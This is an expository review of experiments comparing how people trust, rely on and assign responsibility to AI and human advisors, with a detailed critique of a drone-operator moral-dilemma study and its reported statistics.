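# Reliance on AI advisors and human advisors in team decisions: trust, felt responsibility and stress

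## How advice-taking from AI and humans is measured

People often get advice before making a decision and keep the final say. This advice used to come from other people, but AI systems now also give it on breast scans, loans and treatment plans. Researchers run experiments to see whether people treat advice from the two sources differently.

*Capable but Amoral?* (Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues, 2022) asked online participants to act as a drone operator after an explosion at a chemical factory. Toxic gas was spreading, and the drone carried a limited set of gas masks and had time to land in only one place. One location offered an 83% chance of saving 34 people, another a 51% chance of saving 87, and another a 48% chance of saving 92. An expert, the advisor, recommended a location, and the participant, the decider, chose where to land. Each participant received recommendations from both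 a human expert and an AI. Researchers need separate measures of whether the decider follows the advice, whether they would have chosen the same location anyway, how much they trust the advisor and how responsible they feel afterwards.

### First answer, advice, final answer

Most experiments use the judge-advisor system, a procedure that psychologists devised for human advisors. The person deciding (the "judge") first answers alone, often stating how confident they are. They then see the advice and answer again, and can keep their first answer, adopt the advice or settle somewhere in between.

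Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, asked participants to estimate the number of people in photographs of crowds of 15 to 5,000. Participants guessed, rated their confidence, read the advice and guessed again, with a reminder of their first guess. The same steps work for yes-or-no questions. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, showed participants a stranger's age, education and job, and asked them both before and after they saw an AI's prediction whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year.

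The first answer, given before seeing the advice, matters because agreement alone does not show influence. An operator who chooses what the AI recommended might have chosen it anyway. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) add an ethical reason in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, which is that an error caused by AI advice differs from one the person would have made alone. Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 collected a first answer. The alternative is to show the advice together with the problem. This is closer to how a radiologist works when a scan opens with the software's mark already on it, but it lets the researcher count only agreement.

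Researchers often compare AI and human advisors with a label experiment, in which everyone gets identical advice and only the named source changes. Bogert and colleagues told one group that the number came from "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" and the other that it was the average guess of 5,000 people. In the first two experiments, both groups saw the true count. Since participants were randomly assigned, the label is the likely cause of any reliable difference between the groups.

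This design removes most of what separates an AI from a colleague in practice, such as speed, track record and the chance to ask questions, so it measures only the effect of the word "algorithm". The type of human advisor also varies from study to study. Results about advice from a crowd of 5,000 strangers do not automatically apply to advice from an expert such as a doctor or an officer. The people making the decisions are usually not experts either. Of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used novices, and seven simulated the AI.

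### Weight on advice

When the answer is a number, the standard measure is the weight on advice, the share of the distance to the advice that the decider travels:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first estimates 100, hears 140 and settles on 130 has covered 30 of the 40 points, which gives a weight of 0.75. A weight of 0 means the decider kept their first estimate, and a weight of 1 means they adopted the advice entirely. Values can fall outside this range: a final estimate of 150 would give 1.25, and one of 90, a move away from the advice, would give −0.25.

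The ratio becomes unreliable when the first estimate is close to the advice. If someone starts at 138, hears 140 and ends at 143, the weight is 2.5 for a shift of five points, and if they start at exactly 140, the formula divides by zero. Researchers therefore clean the data. Bogert and colleagues dropped cases where the first estimate equalled the advice and discarded weights above 2 or below −1. The lower cut-off makes sense only for a signed formula, but their printed formula takes absolute values. It can't produce a negative weight, and it would count a step away from the advice as a step towards it. In their first experiment, they also removed 14 people who had always adopted or always ignored the advice, which excluded the most extreme responses on the behaviour being studied.

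The mean weight people give to advice can hide differences in how they use it. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) puts the typical mean in judge-advisor studies at 0.3, a sign that people favour their own judgement. But that mean could come from a person who always moves 30% of the way towards the advice, or from one who ignores it 70% of the time and adopts it fully the other 30%. The family doctors in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* had a mean weight of 0.54, close to an even split between their own estimate and the advice, yet they ignored the advice completely in 29% of their responses. The distance between the first estimate and the advice may also affect the weight, though studies disagree about the direction, so a fair comparison of two advisors keeps that distance equal.

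### Right-or-wrong answers

A diagnosis of benign or malignant has no halfway point. The simplest measures for such tasks are the agreement fraction (how often the final answer matches the advice) and the switch fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the share of initial disagreements in which the decider goes over to the system's answer. Neither takes account of whether the advice was any good. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that do. Both use only the cases in which the decider and the advisor disagree at first and one of them is right:

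| First answer | Advice | Final answer | What the decider did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Switched to correct advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Rejected correct advice |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Kept a correct answer |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Gave up a correct answer |

Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when their own first answer was wrong and the AI's is right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their first answer when it was right and the AI's is wrong. Suppose a doctor judges 100 images. On 20 of them, her first answer is wrong and the AI's is right, and she switches on five, so her relative AI reliance is 25%. On another ten, her first answer is right and the AI's is wrong, and she keeps her answer on nine, so her relative self-reliance is 90%.

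Neither figure means much without the other, because a decider who ignores every recommendation scores 0% on the first and 100% on the second, and one who follows them all scores the reverse. The 223 dermatologists tested in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) scored about 10% and 86%, close to the scores of someone who ignores all advice. A change in the design of the advice can also raise one figure and lower the other, as explanations with examples did in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024).

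In numerical tasks, wrong advice can still be closer to the correct answer than the decider's own estimate. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), a study of advice from language models, gives deciders credit for moving to a less wrong number, but gives no credit for any wrong option on law-school admission questions.

### Why reliance is not overreliance

Reliance is the behaviour of acting on advice. Overreliance means following wrong advice despite having the information or ability to reject it. A high rate of reliance can be sensible. Suppose an AI is right in 90% of cases and the decider in 70%, and nothing in any case shows whether the AI is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues, drawing on earlier work on automation, point out that the decider then does best to follow the AI every time. Judging case by case helps only when the AI's errors have a pattern that a person could spot. Signal detection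 theory offers a way to separate a decider's readiness to accept advice from their skill at telling good advice from bad.

Studies define overreliance differently. When a person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer are all wrong, the case counts as overreliance under what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view. Schemmer and colleagues exclude it because the AI only confirmed a mistake the person had already made. Ten of the 22 reviewed studies take the traditional view and ten follow Schemmer and colleagues, so a reader cannot compare overreliance rates across the two groups without checking the definition.

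The drone operator's case is even harder to measure because, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes, moral advice may have no single correct answer. An experiment on such choices can measure reliance, but it can count errors only if the researchers decide in advance which recommendations are wrong.

### Trust, responsibility and stress

Trust is an attitude, the belief that an advisor will help when the outcome is uncertain and the decider has something to lose. It often leads to reliance, but a person can have one without the other. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a bank client who distrusts the advisor but still concludes that the advice is the best option available. A person can also trust an advisor in general and reject a particular recommendation. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance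 on an AI correlated only moderately (0.43) with how often they followed it, and accounted for about 18% of the variation. Some authors, including Love and colleagues, treat the shift towards advice as a measure of trust, but this measure cannot distinguish trust from reliance without trust, as in the bank client's case.

Tolmeijer and colleagues used a questionnaire that separates capacity trust, the belief that an advisor is able and reliable, from moral trust, the belief that it is sincere, ethical and has integrity. Participants could mark an item as not fitting, which is sensible for an item about whether a program is sincere. The score is the average of the remaining items, so a moral trust score for an AI may be based on fewer answers than a score for a human.

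Studies also need to separate felt responsibility, which is how responsible deciders say they are for the outcome, from attributed responsibility, which is what someone assigns to another party. Tolmeijer and colleagues asked, on a seven-point scale, how far participants held "yourself" morally responsible for the collateral damage, and then asked the same about the human expert or, in the AI condition, about the AI, its programmer and its seller. The ratings do not have to add up to a fixed total, so a decider can blame the programmer heavily and feel no less responsible. We therefore cannot infer from a study of blame for AI systems how responsible the person who took the advice feels.

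The decider's role may affect both how often people accept advice and how responsible they feel. With a human in the loop, nothing happens until the human has received the advice and decided. With a human on the loop, the machine or expert decides and the human can veto. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) recommends the on-the-loop arrangement where humans may decide too slowly. People on the loop accept a decision by not vetoing it, so a high acceptance rate could partly reflect inattention. Tolmeijer and colleagues expected people to feel more responsible in the loop, because people assign more responsibility for acting than for letting something happen.

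Researchers studying advice-taking have given stress far less attention than trust or reliance. They can measure it by asking people how tense they feel, testing saliva for the hormone cortisol, or recording heart rate. Ratings are easy to collect, but they depend on people noticing strain and admitting to it. Cortisol typically peaks twenty minutes or more after a stressful event, so it suits a long exercise better than a series of one-minute trials. Heart rate reacts within seconds, but it also rises with movement, speech and mental effort.

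Workload is the effort a task takes, and time pressure is a short deadline. Both can cause stress, but they are different from it. A chess player can enjoy working very hard, and an operator who has to decide whom to save may be distressed even with all day to do it. Five of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review measured mental demand, which is a workload rating, and the review does not list stress among the common ratings. If AI advice lowers mental demand in an experiment, that does not show that the advice lowers stress.

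### From algorithm aversion to algorithm appreciation

A 2000 meta-analysis of 136 studies found algorithms about 10% more accurate than human judgement, so avoiding them seemed likely to reduce accuracy. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey called this reluctance algorithm aversion, after finding that people who saw an algorithm make a mistake lost more trust in it than people who saw a human make the same mistake. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* (Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues, 2020) described growing evidence that people move less towards advice labelled as statistical than towards the same advice labelled as human. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported the opposite, which they called algorithm appreciation: people gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) linked the direction of the effect to the task,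 with more aversion when the task seemed subjective. The designs of these studies differ too much to show whether public attitudes changed over time. Dietvorst and colleagues let people watch the algorithm fail and then made them choose between its forecast and their own, whereas measuring the weight people give to advice allows for a partial shift and requires no earlier failure. All of these experiments also predate the spread of chatbots as everyday advisors.

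### Three meanings of "team"

In most of the experiments, one person makes a decision after receiving advice. Love and colleagues call this a human–machine team when the advice is a program's estimates. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants received advice from as many as five AI advisors, but each participant decided alone.

*Advice from artificial intelligence* (2024), a review of AI and human advisors, excludes mixed human-AI work teams because whether a person accepts an AI teammate's advice is only a small part of how well the two work together. In aerospace control, for example, the AI teammate can also take actions of its own. The review also excludes AI systems that act until a human overrides them.

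In the everyday sense, a team decision is one that several people make together, such as a panel of doctors or a command staff, with an AI or a human expert advising them. The measures must be redesigned for such teams. Members may disagree before any advice arrives, so the researcher must choose between recording each member's private first answer and asking for a joint one. The researcher must also measure felt responsibility separately for each member.

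## Drone operators advised by an AI expert and a human expert

Tolmeijer and colleagues knew of no earlier experiment that had measured trust, responsibility and reliance together for AI advice on moral choices. They expected algorithm aversion because moral choices seem subjective. They predicted that participants would trust the AI less than the human expert, hold it less responsible and follow its advice less often. The results supported the prediction about responsibility, were mixed on trust and did not support the prediction about reliance.

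### The simulation

The researchers recruited members of the public, rather than drone operators, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Of the 850 people who considered the task, 475 remained after withdrawals, failed comprehension checks and time-outs. The researchers excluded another 47 who had missed a decision, which left 428 with an average age of 26.

Some participants joined a civil protection team and delivered gas masks after the factory explosion. Others joined an air defence unit and had to choose where to shoot down a drone carrying a bomb towards a full football stadium, knowing that people on the ground might die. Both groups had 30 seconds to choose from three options, each with a number of people and a probability. The researchers had first tested a larger set of dilemmas and kept those on which people were most divided.

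The gas-mask example shows why people disagree. The first location offers an 83% chance of saving 34 people, or 28 on average. The second offers a 51% chance of saving 87, or 44.4 on average, and the third a 48% chance of saving 92, or 44.2 on average. Someone who wants the surest rescue picks the first location, while someone who wants to save the most people on average picks the second, which beats the third by 0.2 lives.

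Each participant made four decisions with a human expert and four with an AI, and the researchers randomised which expert came first. Both experts appeared as characters with a picture, and in an earlier test neither picture had looked more trustworthy or competent. Each expert chose the option with the best probability twice and the option with the best average outcome twice, and never chose a clearly bad option.

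Some participants were "in the loop" and made each decision after the expert gave a recommendation, while the others were "on the loop" and could veto the expert's decision. During training, all participants learned that they were ultimately responsible for the outcome. They rated responsibility after each set of four decisions, and at the end they rated their trust in both experts side by side.

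### More able, less moral

The trust questionnaire has 16 descriptions, such as "competent" and "consistent" for capacity trust and "sincere" and "principled" for moral trust. In the questionnaire's manual, *MDMT*, Ullman and Malle (2019) set the ratings from 0 to 7, but Tolmeijer and colleagues do not state which range they used.

| Type of trust | AI expert | Human expert | Size of the difference (d) |
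|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 5.36 | 5.11 | 0.24 |
| Capacity | 5.66 | 5.15 | 0.52 |
| Moral | 4.46 | 5.00 | 0.30 |

The last column gives each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual ratings vary. Participants considered the AI more capable and the human more moral, although both gave advice of the same quality. The difference in capacity is medium and the other two are small. Rating the experts side by side may have encouraged people to contrast them.

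Many participants did not think the moral items applied to the AI. On average, about 121 people marked each moral item as "does not fit" for the AI, more than a quarter of the sample, compared with about 45 for the human expert. For each capacity item, an average of 11 people marked "does not fit" for the AI and 21 for the human. Participants who gave the AI a low rating for sincerity judged it insincere, while those who marked "does not fit" treated sincerity as something a program can neither have nor lack. Tolmeijer and colleagues suggest that participants did not see the AI as a moral agent.

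These missing answers may also explain why the AI scored higher on overall trust. Averaging each advisor's capacity and moral scores gives nearly equal results, 5.06 for the AI and 5.08 for the human. But when participants marked the moral items as not fitting, their overall scores were based mostly on the capacity items, on which the AI did well. The overall score is therefore less informative than the two separate scores.

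Later studies differ on whether people trust moral advice more from AI or from humans. Shryock's *People are skeptical of AI's role in moral decision-making, study finds* describes research led by the University of Kent in which people preferred human moral advisors even when the AI gave identical advice. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* describes a study in which 900 people rated advice on 50 ethical dilemmas and found the language model's advice more morally correct and trustworthy than that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an ethics column for *The New York Times*. Because the model and Appiah gave different advice, the ratings may reflect what the model wrote rather than what people think of AI as a source, whereas the drone operators saw only a recommended location.

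### Who was responsible

Participants felt about equally responsible whether they worked with the AI expert or the human expert (d = 0.005). The instructions may have contributed to this result by telling participants that they were ultimately responsible, which gave them little reason to change their rating when the advisor changed.

The responsibility that participants attributed to others differed much more. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave:

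- the human expert 4.39
- the AI 2.64
- the AI's programmer 3.69
- the AI's seller 3.81

The gap between the two experts is one standard deviation, about twice the difference in capacity trust. Participants held the programmer and the seller about equally responsible, and both more responsible than the AI.

Tolmeijer and colleagues conclude that part of the responsibility shifts from the expert to the people who make and sell the AI. The ratings fit that conclusion but cannot show that responsibility shifted, because participants rated each party separately. The researchers also did not ask about anyone behind the human expert, such as an instructor or a commanding officer, whom participants might have held responsible too.

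Another difficulty is that the question is about responsibility for "the collateral damage". That phrase suits the air defence version, where the operator's choice may kill people on the ground, better than the rescue version, where the gas kills the people the drone does not reach.

### How often participants followed each expert

Participants saw the expert's choice together with the options and did not first answer alone, so the experiment measured only agreement with the expert. They agreed a little more than half the time, compared with a third expected from choosing at random among the three options. Since the advice was always reasonable, we can't tell how much of this agreement the advice caused. We can still compare the two experts because their advice was equally good.

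The table shows the share of participants who chose differently from the expert at each decision. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the type of expert made no difference.

| Decision | Departed from human expert | Departed from AI expert | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 52% | 0.558 |
| Second | 49% | 55% | 0.454 |
| Third | 46% | 39% | 0.002 |
| Fourth | 43% | 38% | below 0.001 |
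| Average | 47% | 46% | not reported |

According to the paper's abstract, people accepted the AI's recommendations and decisions more often than the human expert's. Only the last two of the four decisions support this. In the first two, participants departed from the AI slightly more often than from the human expert, and across all four the averages for the two advisors differ by one percentage point.

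### Checking the printed figures

The p-values do not fit the percentages. The researchers used McNemar's test, which compares the number of people who departed only from the human at a given decision with the number who departed only from the AI, and ignores everyone else. For the second decision, the reported p-value is 0.454. But the six-point gap among 428 people is a difference of about 26 people, which could not produce a p-value above about 0.28, however the individual answers were distributed and even allowing for rounding.

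At the fourth decision, a smaller gap of five points has a p-value below 0.001, which is possible only if almost everyone who departed from the AI also departed from the human expert. If people's choices with the two experts were unrelated, the p-value would be about 0.15. The researchers also report a significant fall in departures from the AI between the third and fourth decisions (p < 0.001), but the lowest possible p-value for the printed change, from 39% to 38%, is about 0.008.

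Some of the percentages or p-values must therefore be wrong, unless they were calculated from different data. The researchers posted their cleaned data online, so someone could repeat the analysis. Until then, the safest conclusion is that participants followed the two experts about equally often. Participants may come to prefer the AI as they gain experience, but testing this would require a new experiment.

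The number of participants also varies between analyses. This can be worked out from each test's degrees of freedom, a figure that depends on how many people or ratings the test includes. Most comparisons of the two experts have 854, which fits 428 people if the test treats their ratings of the AI and the human as coming from two separate groups. A paired test, which accounts for the same people rating both, would have 427. The comparison of felt responsibility has 936, which implies 469 people, and the tests of the expert's role also imply 469. The analyses with 469 people seem to include 41 whom the researchers said they had excluded.

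This probably matters little for the main findings on trust and responsibility. Ignoring the pairing usually makes a test less sensitive, so doing so probably didn't create the large gap in attributed responsibility. The difference in felt responsibility is so small that 41 extra people would hardly change how to interpret it.

The moral trust score is less secure. Its 854 degrees of freedom imply that all 428 people had a moral trust score for the AI, but anyone who marked all eight moral items as "does not fit" should have had none. Tolmeijer and colleagues do not explain what they did then. If they entered a zero, they made the AI's average too low. The zeros would also help explain why the AI's moral scores varied more than the human's (standard deviations of 2.2 and 1.17). Real disagreement about whether an AI can be moral could also explain the wider spread.

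### Advising or deciding

Whether the expert advised or decided made no reliable difference to trust, to how responsible participants felt or to how responsible they held each expert. The researchers had expected participants to feel more responsible when they were in the loop.

The one exception, the programmer's responsibility (p = 0.016), deserves little weight. The reported averages are 3.69 with the human in the loop and 3.70 with the human on the loop, and a gap of 0.01 is far too small to produce that p-value. The effect also varied with the scenario and with which expert came first. The researchers tested six responsibility ratings, and six independent tests have about a one-in-four chance of producing at least one false positive at the usual threshold of 0.05.

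The experiment did not detect an effect of the role on reliance, but a substantial one remains possible. The odds of following the expert differed between the roles by an estimated 45% or so (p = 0.068), and the 95% confidence interval runs from almost no difference to slightly more than double the odds.

The two roles were also very similar. Tolmeijer and colleagues explain that in both, the expert's choice was the default and participants had to select another option if they disagreed. Participants in both roles knew that they were responsible for the outcome. Comparing the roles is therefore a weak test of whether people feel more responsible for acting than for letting something happen. It also provides little evidence about supervisors who watch an automated system for hours and rarely need to intervene.

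Even so, the researchers conclude that designers should worry less about how much control the human has and more about how AI can improve moral decisions. When time is short, they recommend that the AI show which value guided its choice, such as saving the most people on average. When there is more time, it could point out possible biases in the human's reasoning. These proposals are sensible, but the null result for the expert's role is too weak to show that control matters less than people think.

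### The researchers' interpretation

Tolmeijer and colleagues believe that participants followed the AI at least as often as the human expert because their trust in its abilities outweighed their doubts about its morality. They suggest that people may use a "machine heuristic", a mental shortcut of assuming that machines are more objective and less ideological than humans. People may rely more on such shortcuts under time pressure. Neither expert made an obvious mistake that could have damaged trust.

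This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. The researchers do not report whether the people with the highest capacity trust followed the AI most often. Participants rated their trust after making all their decisions, so the ratings may partly reflect those decisions.

The researchers also warn that a person with little real influence over a decision could become a scapegoat for what the AI proposed. Christen, Burri and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Who is controlling whom?* with the air defence scenario. An AI chooses to bring the drone down in a park because few people seem to be there. The supervisor has no time to check and lets the decision stand, but a kindergarten is holding its garden party in the park, and many children die. People would blame the supervisor, who could hardly have known better than the AI.

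The drone experiment supports one part of this argument, that people assign little responsibility to the AI itself. It did not test whether outsiders would blame the operator more after AI advice than after human advice. The operators rated only their own responsibility and that of the experts and the AI's makers, and they felt no more responsible with the AI expert than with the human one.

Christen and colleagues also infer that people may be willing to delegate high-stakes decisions to AI. But the researchers assigned the roles, and participants never chose whether to delegate.

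### What the experiment left open

The design cannot measure overreliance, because neither expert gave bad advice. A participant who accepted every recommendation without checking would have looked the same as one who checked each carefully and agreed. The researchers did not measure stress either. They recorded neither how tense participants felt nor any physical sign of strain, and everyone had the same 30 seconds with both experts. Although the story made participants part of a team, each decided alone, with no colleagues to persuade or share the blame with.

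Later research has addressed each of these gaps, some much more fully than others. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, for example, addressed bad advice by examining trust in unreliable AI recommendations about drone strikes.

Other researchers have measured influence more directly, by asking people to answer both before and after seeing the advice. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied 62 US military cadets who had worked with either a robot or a human advisor for three months. The cadets chose how to balance the lives of soldiers and civilians in a hypothetical war, read their advisor's recommendation to minimise total deaths, and chose again. Of those with a robot advisor, 20 of 41 (49%) changed their answer, compared with 10 of 21 (48%) with a human advisor. The groups were so small that the result is compatible with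 a true difference of 20 percentage points in either direction.

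## Trust and reliance in other comparisons of AI and human advisors

The drone operators and the military cadets took machine advice about as readily as human advice, but both groups were choosing whose lives to save. Meta-analyses covering a broader range of decisions show a mild preference for human advisors on average, but the results vary so much that the average does little to predict what people will do in any particular task.

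### Averages across many experiments

*The Human Superiority Effect in Advice Taking* is a meta-analysis by Jin, Yang, Freling and Janakiraman, published in the *Journal of Public Policy & Marketing*'s special issue on generative AI. It compared experiments in which people had to accept or reject a recommendation with experiments in which they only evaluated what an AI or a human had produced. People who had to decide generally preferred human advice, while those who only evaluated showed no significant preference. The preference for humans was weaker when the decision felt distant, for example because it had little personal relevance.

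*When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, a short AMA summary for practitioners, gives the example that people are more likely to adopt a health plan if a human recommends it, but rate an AI's plan just as highly when they do not have to act on it. It concludes that bystanders see AI advice as equally valid. This overstates the finding, because a difference can also be non-significant when the experiments vary too much to detect it.

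*AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (2025) explains people's preferences between AI and humans by two features of the task. Coders rated how capable people consider AI at each task and how much the task calls for personalisation, or fitting the answer to an individual's circumstances. The meta-analysis covers more than 160 studies and over 80,000 participants, according to MIT Sloan. Co-author Jackson Lu says in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people prefer AI only when they consider it more capable than humans and see no need for personalisation. Forecasting a product's sales and estimating the period of a painting both meet these conditions.

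The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* includes a version of the analysis that splits the tasks at the median rating for each feature. A positive d means participants preferred AI, and a negative d means they preferred humans.

| Perceived AI capability | Need for personalisation | Average preference (d) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 0.20 | 0.09 to 0.30 |
| High | High | −0.36 | −0.53 to −0.20 |
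| Low | High | −0.40 | −0.59 to −0.22 |
| Low | Low | −0.70 | −0.99 to −0.41 |

As the theory predicts, people preferred AI in only one of the four groups of tasks. They disliked AI most where it seemed weak and personalisation hardly mattered, which is odd because only its apparent weakness counts against it there. But the order among the three groups with negative averages is uncertain, because those averages all lie between −0.36 and −0.47 in another version of the analysis, which groups the tasks differently and leaves out eight outliers.

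Even with the favourable combination, a new study could find a modest preference for humans, because the researchers' 80% prediction interval for such tasks runs from −0.26 to 0.66. The pooled studies also cover much more than advice, including restaurant robots, computer-written news and automated job interviews, and their outcomes include attitudes as well as behaviour.

*Not all AI is created equal* (2025) pooled 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants in two decades of consumer experiments. On average, participants were slightly averse to AI (d = −0.21). They reacted most negatively to robots, and more negatively to AI in transport and public safety than in business and management. The aversion has shrunk over time, especially in judgements of performance and competence, and was close to zero in the most recent years. It was also smaller in more realistic experiments.

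AMA recommends human advisors for high-stakes and emotionally sensitive areas such as healthcare, and AI for low-stakes tasks. If *Not all AI is created equal* is right about the trend, the preferences behind this advice may already be fading, which makes the advice less secure. However, professionals may differ from consumers. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites earlier work in which algorithm aversion was often stronger among experts in the field.

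### The advice itself and the name attached to it

People may follow an AI more or less often than a human because of the content of the advice or because of their beliefs about where it came from. Glickman and Sharot (2024) separated these causes in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* by giving some participants false labels for the source of the advice.

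The researchers first showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the sets were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. They then trained an image-recognition network on these answers. The network exaggerated the bias, classifying 65% of new sets as more sad. People who had studied the first group's answers chose "more sad" 55% of the time, which was not a reliable increase in the bias.

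New participants then judged 300 sets each. For each set, they gave an answer, saw an answer from an AI or another person, and could then change their own. There were four groups of 50, and two of them were told the wrong source for the answers they saw.

| Real source | Label | Changed their answer after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 33% |
| Human | AI | 32% |
| AI | Human | 17% |
| Human | Human | 11% |

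Averaged over both sources, the AI label raised the rate of switching by about 18 percentage points, while the real source made a difference of only about three points. The AI was only slightly more accurate at judging faces than people were, with 66% correct compared with 63% for the first group of participants.

The content of the advice affected what participants learned more than its label did. Glickman and Sharot also tracked the answers people gave before seeing each piece of advice. Among those with a correctly labelled AI, the share of "more sad" answers rose from 50% before the exchange to 61% in the last block of trials. The share reached about 55% in both mislabelled groups and did not change reliably with a correctly labelled human. Averaged over all trials with an advisor, the real source shifted people's own answers by about 3.5 percentage points and the label by about two.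 One likely reason is that an AI's errors are more consistent than a person's, which makes its bias easier to learn.

People in this experiment switched more readily because they believed the advisor was an AI. But the human advisor was another participant with no special skill, and the task was a quick visual judgement on which people had reason to doubt themselves. An AI would be less likely to have this advantage over an experienced human advisor.

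### Working with an advisor, observing one and being assessed by one

Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin compared trust in AI and human advisors in three online experiments in 2020 and 2021. Participants decided on loan applications, estimated the share of suspicious tissue in simulated X-rays, or judged the reactivity of the contents of containers at a chemical plant. Each participant received ten recommendations from one of three advisors: an experienced colleague, an AI based on neural networks, or a well-established decision support system with a fixed algorithm. The researchers told all participants that their advisor was more than 90% reliable. Participants rated their trust from 0 to 100, and the final analysis of each experiment included between 268 and 281 people.

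| Task | Human colleague | AI | Decision support system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 84.7 | 76.4 | 78.3 |
| X-rays | 82.6 | 65.7 | 69.6 |
| Chemical plant | 78.8 | 66.8 | 67.1 |

Participants trusted the human more in all three tasks. They trusted the two machines about equally, so the AI's novelty does not explain the gap. The researchers had expected the opposite because earlier studies had found that people hold machines to a higher standard and trust them more at first. They point out that the human in those studies was not an expert. This may also help explain why their results differ from Glickman and Sharot's, although the two teams used different tasks and measured different things.

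The Berlin participants also agreed more strongly that the human took responsibility for the recommendations than that the AI did. The gap was 1.4 to 2.4 points on a seven-point scale, similar to the gap in the drone experiment.

Participants answered differently when asked whether they would want this type of advisor alone to assess them. For loans, willingness averaged 3.68 out of 7 for the AI and 2.79 for the human. For the chemical plant, where participants imagined living near the storage site, it averaged 3.30 for the AI and 2.35 for the human. For X-rays, the AI (2.35) had no reliable advantage over the human (2.19), but the decision support system (3.10) did.

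The researchers suggest that people value broad experience in a colleague but consistency and impartiality in an assessor. However, all of these averages are below the midpoint of 4, so participants were generally unwilling to let any single advisor assess them, and mostly objected less to the machines. The question also removed the human decision-maker. A loan applicant might accept an AI's assessment more or less easily if a bank employee made the final decision.

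Jin and colleagues' distinction between deciders and bystanders does not cover people under assessment, who are neither. It does fit an experiment in *When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?*, in which participants only observed. They read about an employee who refused to help a colleague with a reputation for selfishness, then saw a manager judge the refusal as good or bad. Most people rate such behaviour close to neutral, which makes it useful for studying whether they accept someone else's verdict. Participants accepted the judgement to a similar extent whether the manager was a human or an AI.

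In a second experiment, participants saw an AI manager and a human manager disagree. They preferred the AI's judgement when the AI approved of the refusal and the human condemned it, but had no preference when the positions were reversed. The researchers suggest that a human who approves may appear to endorse retaliation, while an AI appears to apply a rule, but they did not measure how participants saw the managers' motives. Only one of the comparisons produced a preference, so it could be a chance result and should be tested in another experiment before anyone relies on it.

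### Personal tasks and high stakes

Castelo and colleagues' idea that people accept algorithms for objective tasks and avoid them for subjective ones has mixed support. When people sorted faces at a glance, a task with correct answers, they switched their answers more for the AI than for the human. But when participants judged containers at a chemical plant, which also has correct answers and involves no personal information, they trusted the human 12 points more than the AI. The gap was smaller for loans, at about eight points, even though the applicants had names, jobs and families.

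In the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, coders rated how much logical reasoning and emotion each task involved, but these ratings did not predict when people would prefer AI. The AI's perceived ability, together with the need for personalisation, was more informative. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025), a meta-analysis of 287 effect sizes, also found that an AI's capability influences whether people accept it. People may simply consider AI capable at many objective tasks and incapable at others.

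People do not always favour the human when the stakes are high, either. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) reports two experiments in which 5,639 people could make a moral choice themselves or delegate it, some to an AI and others to another participant. The choice was between a $5 donation for a mosquito net for one child and a $7 donation for vitamin A supplements for seven children. Participants knew nothing about how the AI or the other person would choose, and those who delegated would not learn the outcome. The researchers paid out one donation in ten.

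In the first experiment, with 800 people who were mostly students, 17% delegated the decision to the AI and 6.75% to the human. It made no significant difference whether participants chose which charity would receive money or which would lose it. In the second experiment, with samples chosen to resemble the German and US populations, 27.8% delegated to the AI and 18.3% to the human. Most people in every group made the decision themselves.

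The second experiment also compared real donations with hypothetical ones. When the donation was hypothetical, 25.9% of participants delegated to the AI and 20.7% to the human. When it was real, 29.7% delegated to the AI and 15.9% to the human. Making the donation real therefore widened the AI's lead from about five percentage points to 14, whereas AMA's summary would suggest that people turn to humans when more is at stake.

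One explanation is that AMA's summary groups low stakes with psychological distance, although the two can occur separately. These donations could affect whether a child survived, but the participants would never meet the children. The drone operators also made decisions about strangers, whereas a health plan affects the person who receives the advice. People may want a human advisor mainly when the decision affects their own lives, but Hüholt and Szech did not test that.

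Hüholt and Szech's experiments also differ from advice-taking in two ways. First, people who delegate give up the decision, while people who receive advice still have to make it. Second, the human delegate was an unknown participant rather than an expert. They argue that expertise matters less for moral dilemmas, which have no clearly right answer. But many people seek moral advice from someone with experience, and an anonymous stranger is a weak substitute.

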